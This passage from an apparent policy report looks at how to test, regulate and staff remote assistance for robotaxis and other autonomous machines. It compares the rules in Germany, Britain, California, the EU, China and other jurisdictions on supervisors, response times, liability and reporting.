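By the rule of three, assistants would have to correctly judge all of 150 scenes with dangerous objects to show, with 95% confidence, that their error rate is below 2%. To show with the same confidence that two assistants are both wrong less than 0.04% of the time, they would need 7,500 scenes without a shared mistake. The scenes must include poor light as often as it occurs in real operation, or the test will underestimate the error rates.

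Other tasks need their own arguments. A remote intervention guide from DGITM (2024), a directorate of the French transport ministry, also covers remote work on automated loading equipment and communication with first responders. An error rate for objects in the road does not measure how well staff do either task.

### Design requirements and their tests

The failures described so far suggest seven requirements for a machine and its helpers, each of which a developer can test.

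| Requirement | Test |
|---|---|
| Detect the need for help | Outsiders set up confusing scenes, and testers count those where the machine neither copes nor asks |
| Stay safe unanswered | Testers ignore requests and cut the link at random moments, including halfway through a manoeuvre |
| Ask neutral questions | Assistants judge the same recorded scenes with different wordings and opposite machine suggestions |
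| Check answers | Testers send wrong answers, and correct ones that arrive after the scene has changed |
| Degrade under overload | The operator replays its busiest hour with twice the requests and a third of the staff missing |
| Log every intervention | An outside investigator reconstructs a session from the log alone |
| Allow physical recovery | A firefighter who has never handled the machine moves it while the network is down |

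Test results can depend on who chooses the test scenes. At Quantico, the helicopter passed when the test team placed the obstacles. The trouble with sandbags appeared only when Marines prepared a landing zone in their usual way.

In the overload test, the operator should check that waiting cars end up out of the way and that urgent requests reach someone. It shouldn't expect every car to get a prompt answer. For neutral questions, a few disagreements are normal because people vary, but a consistent shift towards whatever the machine suggested is a warning sign.

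UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), the third edition of the standard UL 4600, has the broadest scope of the current documents. It sets out how to build and evaluate a safety case for vehicles that normally operate without human supervision, but the "item" under assessment also includes any infrastructure, services and support processes that materially affect safety. A help desk therefore belongs in the safety case if the car's safety depends on it.

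ANSI/UL 4600 excludes the risks that people add or remove by driving or supervising a vehicle, so a company that relies on remote drivers needs further evidence about those risks. UL also warns that the standard's requirements are necessary but may not be sufficient. According to *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, the standard does not require any particular technology or design approach. This suits a fast-changing field but leaves developers to choose many of the details. According to the same page, updates were expected every year or two, but the March 2023 edition was still the most recent in June 2026.

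The AVSC guidance concentrates on the exchange between car and assistant. SAE International's *AVSC Best Practice for ADS Remote Assistance Use Case* (2023) gives examples of triggers for a request, lists data that the assistant may need, describes the steps of a response and makes suggestions about training. A companion document, *AVSC Best Practice for ADS Remote Assistance Training and Human Factors* (August 2026), covers the training, qualification and assessment of assistants. These are the right subjects to cover to reduce wrong answers from assistants. BSI, the British standards body, offers similar guidance on selecting and training remote operators and designing their workstations.

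ISO 7856 is more specific, with test procedures and requirements for communication delay, the assistant's field of view and data storage. If the right kind of support is unclear, the shuttle requests assistance first, and remote driving only if assistance doesn't solve the problem. A remote driver may then move the shuttle at up to 6 km/h for no more than 60 seconds, which limits the distance to 100 metres. The shuttle must be stationary at the start and end of remote driving, and it stops if the connection falls below the required quality. *Remote Assistance or Remote Driving* (2025) instead proposes choosing the form of support based on the operational design domain and the planned uses.

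ISO 7856 includes a measure called the distance error due to latency, which is how far the real distance between the shuttle and the fastest other road user may differ from the distance the remote person sees. If a car approaches a stationary shuttle at 50 km/h and the picture is 300 ms old, the car is about 4.2 metres closer than it looks. The standard also requires the clocks in the vehicle and control centre to agree within 0.05 seconds. This helps with the logging requirement, because an investigator may need to know whether an answer came before or after a traffic light changed.

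The standard's six scenarios each concern one shuttle, so they would not test what happens when a hundred vehicles need help at once. Its speed limit also excludes ordinary robotaxis. ISO's committee draft *Road Vehicles* describes human capabilities and limits in remote support and gives guidance on evaluating people and automation together, though again only at low speed. ISO's *Intelligent transport systems* project on the classification and performance of remote support began in January 2026.

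Even the vocabulary is unsettled. UNECE's *Remote Support for Automated Driving Systems*, a proposal to a United Nations working group, counts 19 references to remote functions in a UN text on automated driving and finds that the text defines only "remote termination". Until the other terms are defined, a buyer who reads that a vehicle uses "remote assistance" should ask what happens when the assistant is wrong.

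### Approval over a long life

Even the best tests cover only one version of the system, under the conditions at the time. Topcu and colleagues therefore propose that engineers verify a design provisionally, keep checking whether its assumptions still hold, and revise it when they don't. Approval would have to be renewed, as a pilot's medical certificate does.

An authority can begin by approving a narrow range of behaviour. Costello and colleagues suggest using the checklist that naval helicopter crews already follow before landing. It covers the size, slope and elevation of the landing zone, the wind, the escape route and the available power. The software could make its own decisions while the helicopter stayed within these limits, and would return to known behaviour when it reached one. The authority would then approve the helicopter based on what it will not do, which is easier to specify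 than good judgement. Similarly, a robotaxi might accept permission to drive over an object only if the object is under a few centimetres high and the light is good.

The operator can then widen the limits in stages. Suppose it wants to show that unsafe acceptances happen less than once per 100,000 vehicle-hours, a tenth of the rate in the example. By the rule of three, it needs 300,000 vehicle-hours without an unsafe acceptance. This takes 200 days with 100 cars and less than a week with 3,000.

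Over a fixed 300,000 hours, the public's exposure is the same with either fleet. A small fleet is safer because it does less damage before engineers can confirm a problem and stop the cars. If the true rate is still one unsafe acceptance per 10,000 hours and engineers need two days to respond to the first, a fleet of 3,000 will run another 90,000 hours and have about nine more, while a fleet of 100 will run 3,000 hours and probably have none.

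Slow staging is harder on small companies. One with 60 cars would need 11 months to collect the same evidence. Topcu and colleagues warn that regulation should not keep out smaller firms with something useful to offer. But a weaker test for them would expose the public to more risk per journey. Small companies could instead start with fewer permissions, which would require less evidence.

After release, the operator needs limits that trigger withdrawal, and it should set them before it knows the results. At the target rate of one unsafe acceptance per 100,000 hours, the illustrative fleet would average about three a week. Suppose the operator withdraws the permission after eight in one week. A fleet that is meeting its target will still reach eight by chance in about 1.6% of weeks, or less than once a year. If the rate rises tenfold, the fleet will almost certainly reach eight in the first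 week. If the rate only doubles, reaching eight in a week would take about three weeks on average.

These limits work only if someone finds the unsafe acceptances, including those that did no harm, so the operator should also watch for earlier signs, such as more errors on the recorded test scenes, longer waits or a rising share of requests of a new type. Some events, such as a car driving over a person because an assistant said "yes", are serious enough that the operator should act after the first rather than wait for seven more.

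The operator can often withdraw a single permission and leave the rest of the service running. This makes it easier to act early, because a manager who can only choose between grounding the whole fleet and doing nothing has a strong reason to wait.

Topcu and colleagues ask when an update should lead to recertifying the system, its human operators or both. A new camera changes what assistants see, so both the car's checks and the assistants' accuracy need retesting. If the fleet operator rewords a question, it has to repeat the test for neutral wording, and if it opens a new help centre, it has to assess the staff there. A larger fleet needs another overload test, even if its software is unchanged.

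An improvement to the car can also make earlier measurements of the assistants' error rate out of date. If new software resolves the easy requests, the assistants are left with the harder ones, and their error rate could rise even though their ability hasn't changed. The operator should therefore measure the error rate again on the new mix of requests before reducing staff.

### The objection that this tests on the public

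Critics object that staged release is an experiment on the public. Unlike volunteers in a drug trial, pedestrians who cross in front of a robotaxi have not consented to take part. The company decides what to test and earns the fares, while other people bear part of the risk.

Topcu and colleagues describe the difficulty behind this practice as a chicken-or-egg dilemma. Nobody should deploy autonomous systems at scale without proper assurance, but complete assurance is impossible without deployment at scale. They think certification and regulation could help through calculated risk-taking. They also warn that weak requirements expose the public to risk now, while very strict ones may hold back technology that would have protected people later. If robotaxis injure fewer pedestrians than human drivers do, as Waymo's data suggest, delaying them would mean more pedestrian injuries.

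People already accept something similar with new drivers. An examiner watches a learner for less than an hour, and the learner then gains most of their experience among people who never agreed to it. However, a software fault can affect thousands of cars on the same day, while a novice's bad habit affects only one. This is a good reason to demand smaller stages and faster withdrawal from fleets than from individual drivers.

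The reply justifies road testing only for what developers cannot learn elsewhere. They can measure assistants' errors with recorded scenes, send wrong answers to a car on a closed track and simulate an overload, without endangering pedestrians. A company that discovers these weaknesses through near misses on public roads cannot use the chicken-or-egg dilemma as a defense. Developers still need public roads to find situations that nobody thought to record. Bystanders cannot individually consent to this testing, but an authority can act for them if it knows the withdrawal limits in advance, receives the results and has the power to stop the trial.

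## What the law requires of operators and remote helpers

An authority needs legal power to stop an unsafe service or insist on enough helpers. Legislators make help available in different ways. Germany requires a qualified person to supervise each vehicle, Britain makes a licensed company responsible, and EU machinery law requires a supervisory function that the machine cannot run without.

### Germany's technical supervisor

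Germany has allowed Level 4 vehicles in approved operating areas since 2021. The Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr's *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (2022) sets detailed rules for approving and operating them. The ordinance took effect in July 2022 and was last amended in May 2026. Each vehicle must have a technical supervisor (*Technische Aufsicht*), a person who can deactivate it and approve manoeuvres but does not have to watch it constantly.

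The supervisor needs a degree or technician's diploma in a field such as mechanical or electrical engineering, training from the manufacturer and a driving licence for that class of vehicle. The supervisor may delegate work to people with three years' experience in transport or the motor trade. These delegates must train with the manufacturer every year and pass a practical test that includes simulated breakdowns, and they need a licence if they approve manoeuvres. An engineer could therefore be in charge of a control room where other people answer most requests.

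The supervisor must act without undue delay, but the rules do not set a response time in seconds or a maximum number of vehicles per supervisor. To have an operating area approved, the vehicle's keeper, usually the fleet company, must prove that someone can deactivate the vehicle and approve manoeuvres at all times. If this is no longer assured, the authority must revoke the approval.

*Autonomes Fahren* (2026), a paper by the German parliament's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages), sets out requirements for the vehicle itself. The vehicle must request approval early enough for the supervisor to respond, refuse a manoeuvre that would endanger people, and bring itself to a minimal risk condition if the connection fails.

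If someone is hurt, the keeper is liable even without fault, and a failure of the automation does not normally excuse them. The supervisor is liable only for a negligent or deliberate breach of duty. Victims can claim directly from the keeper's insurer, so they do not have to find out whether the software or a person made the mistake. The research service considers the division of costs between insurers and manufacturers a bigger unsolved problem.

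Kleemann and Arzt (2021), in *Das Gesetz zum „autonomen“ Fahren in Deutschland*, observed that private owners could hardly meet the keeper's obligations, which include a daily check that starts with a test drive and a full inspection every 90 days. Bitkom's *Rechtsrahmen für autonomes Fahren zukunftsfest gestalten* (2026), a position paper from the digital industry's association, calls the fixed 90-day interval disproportionate because the vehicles continuously diagnose themselves. The argument is reasonable for faults the software can detect, but an inspector may also find faults it misses.

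### Remote driving in Germany

The Bundesministerium für Verkehr's *Straßenverkehr-Fernlenk-Verordnung* (2025) sets separate rules for remote driving. It took effect on 1 December 2025 and expires at the end of November 2030. The remote driver must be physically in Germany, work for the keeper, be at least 21 and have held a European licence for three years. They may drive only one vehicle at a time. The keeper must have enough qualified drivers available. Authorities can also set conditions on control-room staffing, according to the law firm CMS's commentary, *Fernlenk-Verordnung ermöglicht teleoperiertes Fahren*.

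The ordinance deals with delay by limiting speed. The delay from camera to screen, plus the delay from the controls to the vehicle, should not exceed 0.2 seconds in total. If it does, the driver has to slow down until the vehicle covers no more ground during the delay than it would have in 0.2 seconds at the original speed:

new speed = original speed × 0.2 ÷ total delay in seconds.

At a delay of 0.25 seconds, a car travelling at 50 km/h must slow to 40 km/h. At 0.38 seconds, the delay in the earlier example based on Motional's figures, it would have to slow to about 26 km/h. Tying the speed limit to the delay seems better than setting a single cut-off, because the same delay is much less dangerous at low speed.

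A remote driver is legally the vehicle's driver, so after an accident the law presumes they were at fault unless they prove otherwise. A technical supervisor faces no such presumption. The vehicle's keeper is liable in both cases, regardless of fault.

Each keeper must also pay for independent research into the effects on traffic and remote drivers, and into whether the rules make sense. The final report is due three years after the vehicle's registration. Legislators should therefore have some evidence before they decide what will replace the ordinance in 2030.

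### Britain's licensed operator

The Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which became law in May 2024, makes a licensed operator responsible for journeys with "no user in charge", meaning that nobody in the vehicle has to be ready to drive. The operator must detect and respond to problems during these journeys. To get a licence, a company must be of good repute, financially sound and capable of doing the work.

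The Act leaves licensing details to regulations, so it does not itself specify a response time, a staffing ratio or qualifications for individual helpers. The government planned to have the full system in place in the second half of 2027, with smaller commercial pilots before then.

A separate company may be responsible for how the vehicle drives. This *authorised self-driving entity* will often be the developer, and may also hold the operator's licence. Under an earlier law from 2018, the insurer compensates people injured by a car that was driving itself, and can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault.

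This gives a company more freedom to organise its help desk than the German system does. The company can use engineers for faults and trained drivers for traffic situations, and it remains responsible when an employee leaves. But until regulations set standards, "capable" could be interpreted in many ways.

### California's rules on emergency contact

On 28 April 2026, California adopted new autonomous vehicle rules, which the California State Assembly (2026) describes as the most significant update since the state first permitted driverless testing in 2018. According to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), manufacturers must respond to calls from first responders within 30 seconds. Officials can also send an electronic message closing an area to autonomous vehicles, and the manufacturer then has two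 minutes to direct its fleet to leave or avoid it. The emergency provisions took effect on 1 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *California Department of Motor Vehicles autonomous vehicle regulations*.

The California DMV's rules set licence and training requirements for remote assistants and remote drivers. Its *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that the department changed its definitions of both roles to match SAE's J3016 after companies objected that its proposals did not fit industry practice. The DMV's announcement mentions no limit on the number of vehicles per assistant.

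The 30-second rule covers calls from first responders, not requests from cars, so a company could comply while its cars waited ten minutes for advice. The rule is still useful, given how long callers waited on Waymo's emergency line during the San Francisco blackout.

The DMV can now restrict a company's fleet size, locations, speed or operation in bad weather instead of suspending its whole permit. Inside Global Tech notes that robotaxi companies must still meet separate requirements from the state's Public Utilities Commission. Civil liability for injuries still depends mainly on ordinary state law.

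### UN, EU and Chinese rules

In January 2026, a United Nations working party endorsed a draft global regulation on automated driving systems, with a final vote planned for June. The UN procedure gives countries six months to object, so the regulation could not have taken effect much before 2027. The draft relies on a manufacturer's safety case, audits of how the manufacturer manages safety, and monitoring after release. These could cover remote help, but they do not set the number of people a company must employ.

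EU Regulation 2022/1426 has allowed fully automated vehicles to be approved since 2022. It mentions a "remote intervention operator" only where the vehicle's safety concept includes one, and does not allow this person to drive. Each country decides who may supervise these vehicles on its roads and who is liable. In May 2026, the German parliament's research service reported that EU approval was still limited to small series of up to 1,500 vehicles a year.

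China's transport ministry was more specific about staffing. Its trial guidelines of December 2023 let fully autonomous taxis use remote safety officers in designated areas, with the city government's consent, if there was at least one officer for every three vehicles. The officers had to be trained and able to handle emergencies, and the transport company was responsible for safety. The guidelines gave no response time in seconds. Human Progress reports that regulators have since loosened the ratio.

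### US federal law

NHTSA sets standards for vehicles and can order recalls, while the states license drivers and decide who may operate on their roads. No federal rule specifies where remote assistants must work, what qualifications they need, how fast they must answer or how many vehicles they may support. NHTSA requires companies to report certain crashes, but this requirement doesn't cover a remote assistant's wrong answer that doesn't lead to a crash.

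On 31 March 2026, Senator Edward J. Markey asked NHTSA to investigate the companies' remote assistance. His office said he was also preparing a bill covering remote assistants' location and qualifications, connection delays, and reporting.

### Machinery, ships and drones

The EU Machinery Regulation became law in 2023 and applies from 20 January 2027. It covers machines such as farm robots and autonomous warehouse trucks. A supervisor must be able to receive information remotely, including warnings of dangerous situations, and the machine must not operate when this supervisory function is inactive.

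The supervisor may only start the machine, stop it, or move it to a safe position and state, and only while they can see its working area directly or on a screen. The regulation sets no limit on how many machines one person may supervise, which seems to leave the number to the manufacturer's risk assessment and the employer. The manufacturer is responsible for the design. A separate directive requires EU product liability law to cover software in products sold after 9 December 2026.

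The International Maritime Organization planned to adopt a voluntary code for autonomous ships in May 2026 and aims to adopt a mandatory one by July 2030, which would take effect in January 2032. One of its working groups agreed that every autonomous ship should have a human master who can intervene, though the master need not be aboard and may be responsible for several ships under certain conditions. This gives each ship a named person, as in Germany. Existing maritime law still governs shipowners' liability.

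Under Part 107 of the US federal aviation rules, a drone pilot must hold a certificate, keep the aircraft in sight, and fly only one aircraft at a time. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can waive the last two requirements. In August 2025, the FAA proposed a new Part 108 for routine flights beyond visual line of sight. Under the proposal, the company would be responsible, an operations supervisor would be in charge of safety, and flight coordinators would oversee the flights. The final rule may differ.

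The table compares the main requirements.

| Rules | Who must be available | Response time | Machines per person | Who is liable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, autonomous driving | Technical supervisor or trained delegate | Without undue delay | No fixed limit | Keeper without fault, supervisor if at fault |
| Germany, remote driving | Remote driver in Germany | Continuous control | 1 | Keeper without fault, driver if presumed fault stands |
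| Britain | Licensed operator | Left to regulations | Left to regulations | Insurer pays first |
| California | Manufacturer with qualified remote staff | 30 seconds for first responders | None announced | Mainly under state law |
| EU vehicle approval | Remote operator, if the design needs one | No general figure | No general limit | Under national law |
| China, 2023 guidelines | Remote safety officer | No figure | 3 | Transport company responsible for safety |
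| EU machinery | Supervisor | No general figure | No general limit | Manufacturer for defects, others under national law |
| Ships, voluntary code | Master, possibly ashore | No general figure | Several, under conditions | Mainly the shipowner |
| US drones, Part 107 | Certified pilot | Continuous control | 1, unless the FAA waives the limit | Under state law, with federal penalties for violations |

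### How the rules treat a wrong answer

In the Oltorf Street case in Austin, an assistant's wrong answer led a Waymo car to pass a school bus illegally, without hitting anyone.

If something similar happened in Germany, the rule that vehicles must refuse dangerous manoeuvres might not prevent it, because the car would first have to recognise the danger. If the car injured a child, the keeper's insurer would have to pay, however well the company had trained the assistant. If nobody was hurt, there would be no damages to claim, so any consequences would depend on the police or the licensing authority. The authority may use stored vehicle data to check whether the company is meeting the conditions of its approval.

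Under the full British system, the regulator could hold companies responsible without proving that an individual was negligent. But if the developer and the operator were separate companies, the developer could blame the employee's wrong answer, and the operator could blame a badly worded question. Their licences and contracts should specify who tests the wording of questions and who measures assistants' accuracy.

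In California, a police officer can now send the manufacturer a "Notice of AV Noncompliance" for a moving violation, whether the software or the remote assistant made the mistake. This seems the most practical response to the Austin case, because it works even when no one was injured and does not require the officer to investigate the software.

NHTSA's recall power is less suited to one person's mistake, which is hard to describe as a vehicle defect. It applies more easily when the software displays a confusing question or accepts answers that it should check. Chinese regulators would probably hold the transport company accountable, since it is responsible for its remote safety officers.

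EU approval of the vehicle could take account of how it handles bad advice, but national law would determine who pays. Under EU machinery law, the supervisor cannot tell the machine to treat an object as an empty bag, which removes many opportunities for wrong answers. The supervisor could still restart the machine when they shouldn't, and the machine would get stuck more often if no one else could tell it what an object is.

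At sea, the master would be the first person responsible for a wrong instruction, even if a colleague ashore had sent it. The pilot in command of a drone would be responsible in the same way under Part 107. The proposed Part 108 would move more of that responsibility to the company operating the drone.

### A hundred vehicles waiting at once

Suppose a company's entire fleet of 100 cars stops and each car needs one minute of remote help. Under China's original ratio, 34 people would be on duty and could help every car within three minutes. At Waymo's ratio of about 43 vehicles per assistant, three people would need 34 minutes.

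In Germany, the authority could question whether approval of manoeuvres was still available "at all times". Any stopped car that endangered or obstructed traffic would also have to leave the road without delay. The supervisor may then use the stored data to investigate why it stopped. Clearing the road before diagnosing a fault makes sense, but after a collision someone should look under the car before it moves.

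The rule would require many crews if all the cars had to be towed. Remote drivers could each move only one car at a time. The keeper must have enough drivers for its service, but it is unclear whether that means enough to move every car at once.

California's two-minute rule is easier to meet than it sounds, because it only requires a company to direct its fleet to leave or avoid the area. A car stuck behind other cars cannot leave, and the DMV could then restrict the size of the company's fleet. The 30-second rule would at least let officials say which cars to move first. City staff called Waymo's emergency line 31 times during the blackout. If all those calls had come within two hours and lasted ten minutes each, they would have kept between two and three people busy on average, so a company could staff such a line cheaply.

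In Britain, the operator would be responsible for the delay, but the licensing regulations would determine how much it had to prepare. NHTSA could investigate whether a software defect had stopped the cars, but it has no staffing standard to enforce. EU vehicle approval rules would require each car to reach a minimal risk condition, and EU machinery law would require machines to stay stationary while their supervisory function was inactive. None of these rules guarantees that the stopped cars and machines would be out of the way.

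Ships and drones need different rules because not all of them can just stop. A master responsible for several ships might have to choose which to help first. Under Part 107's normal limit, each drone would have its own pilot, but a company with a waiver would need a plan to land many aircraft without a pilot attending to each one.

Smith has argued for four years that J3016 should set a minimum standard for a minimal risk condition. He thinks a car that pauses in a live lane where a human driver would not may belong at Level 3 instead of Level 4. German law already sets a similar standard by requiring the vehicle to stop in as safe a place as possible and switch on its hazard lights.

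Smith also wants emergency plans to cover communications failures and situations where remote assistants and recovery crews are overwhelmed, and wants local officials involved from the start. A US transport advisory committee, since disbanded, recommended similar planning in 2024. Such plans would have been more useful in San Francisco and Wuhan than a staffing ratio alone, because those stoppages also involved blocked roads and possibly a network failure.

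### Where remote staff work and what licences they hold

Senator Markey wants national standards for where remote assistants are located. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* reports his concern that overseas assistants could endanger safety, national security and privacy. Regulators can inspect a domestic control room and summon its staff more easily than a foreign one. Companies could address part of this concern by promising regulators access to recordings and foreign centres, but regulators would find those promises harder to enforce abroad.

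Waymo defends its Philippine centres by pointing to its staff training and network layout. Staff in Asia can also cover the American night during their own daytime, which might reduce fatigue. The assistant in the Austin case was in Michigan, so a location rule would not have prevented that mistake.

A location rule seems better justified for remote driving, because the driver can be personally responsible for a traffic offence and delay affects their control of a moving car. Germany requires remote drivers to be in the country but sets no such condition in its qualification rules for technical supervisors.

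Licensing requirements differ in how closely they match a remote helper's work. An engineering degree may help someone diagnose a failed power supply, but it doesn't show that they can recognise a stop arm in a blurred picture. A driving licence is more relevant to traffic, though it is little evidence that someone can interpret remote images. Germany's annual test with simulated breakdowns is closer to the job. An independent examiner could add recorded traffic scenes to such a test, so that outsiders would not have to rely on a company's own certificates.

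Training requirements can also keep out smaller operators. When Germany was preparing its remote-driving rules, the freight forwarders' association DSLV objected in its *Stellungnahme zum Entwurf einer Verordnung über Ausnahmen von straßenverkehrsrechtlichen Vorschriften* (2024) that hauliers, car-hire firms and car-sharing companies could not set up their own training centres. The final ordinance still requires the keeper to provide the training. An approved outside school could probably train drivers equally well, as long as the keeper remained responsible for checking their skills.

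### Whether to fix a staffing ratio

A fixed ratio is easy to enforce because an inspector can count the people in a control room. It also stops a company from cutting staff based on optimistic forecasts. A fixed ratio was a sensible precaution when regulators had little experience with driverless taxis, especially if they expected remote staff to watch the cars closely.

The same ratio of one person for every three cars could be wasteful for a large fleet whose cars only send requests for help. A fleet of 3,000 cars would need 1,000 people. If each car sent one request an hour and each answer took one minute, each person would be busy only 5% of the time, and boredom could make them less alert. Waymo's assistants only answer requests, so a ratio designed for monitoring would not suit its service.

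A response-time standard would fit better. A regulator could require that assistants answer 99% of urgent requests within ten seconds, including during a simulated power cut. The company could meet the standard with more staff or with cars that asked fewer unnecessary questions. But the regulator would also have to check whether the answers were accurate and what mistakes cars made without asking. Otherwise, the company could meet the target by rushing its staff and making cars less likely to ask for help. A temporary staffing ratio for new services would combine some of the advantages of both approaches if the company could replace it after passing such tests.

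### Public reporting of interventions

California has dropped the disengagement reports it required from companies testing autonomous vehicles. In its statement of reasons, the DMV says the reports provided no meaningful safety insights because they included routine and precautionary interventions. Companies wanted a narrower measure, and a test driver's takeover now counts only if it was because of a relevant system failure. The DMV also collects data on immobilised vehicles, hard braking and miles travelled.

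This removes a misleading measure, but the new measures could miss a case like Oltorf Street. The car did not crash or become immobilised, and the NTSB's account mentions no system failure or hard braking. The state might learn of such an event only if a police officer issued a notice. The announcement of the new rules does not mention a public count of remote assistance sessions.

Germany requires more detail during testing. A company's development plan must provide for sharing data with the federal motor authority on how often and for how long people approved alternative manoeuvres, together with the weather and software version. Because the data go to the authority, a company has less reason to fear that competitors will see them, but researchers and city officials would have to rely on what the authority chose to publish.

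Markey wants stronger reporting in the United States. Waymo and May Mobility treat their figures as confidential, but that is a weak reason not to give regulators reports of wrong answers, delays and cars that blocked emergency services. If they had these reports, regulators could promptly release details when someone was hurt or a vehicle broke the law on a remote helper's advice.
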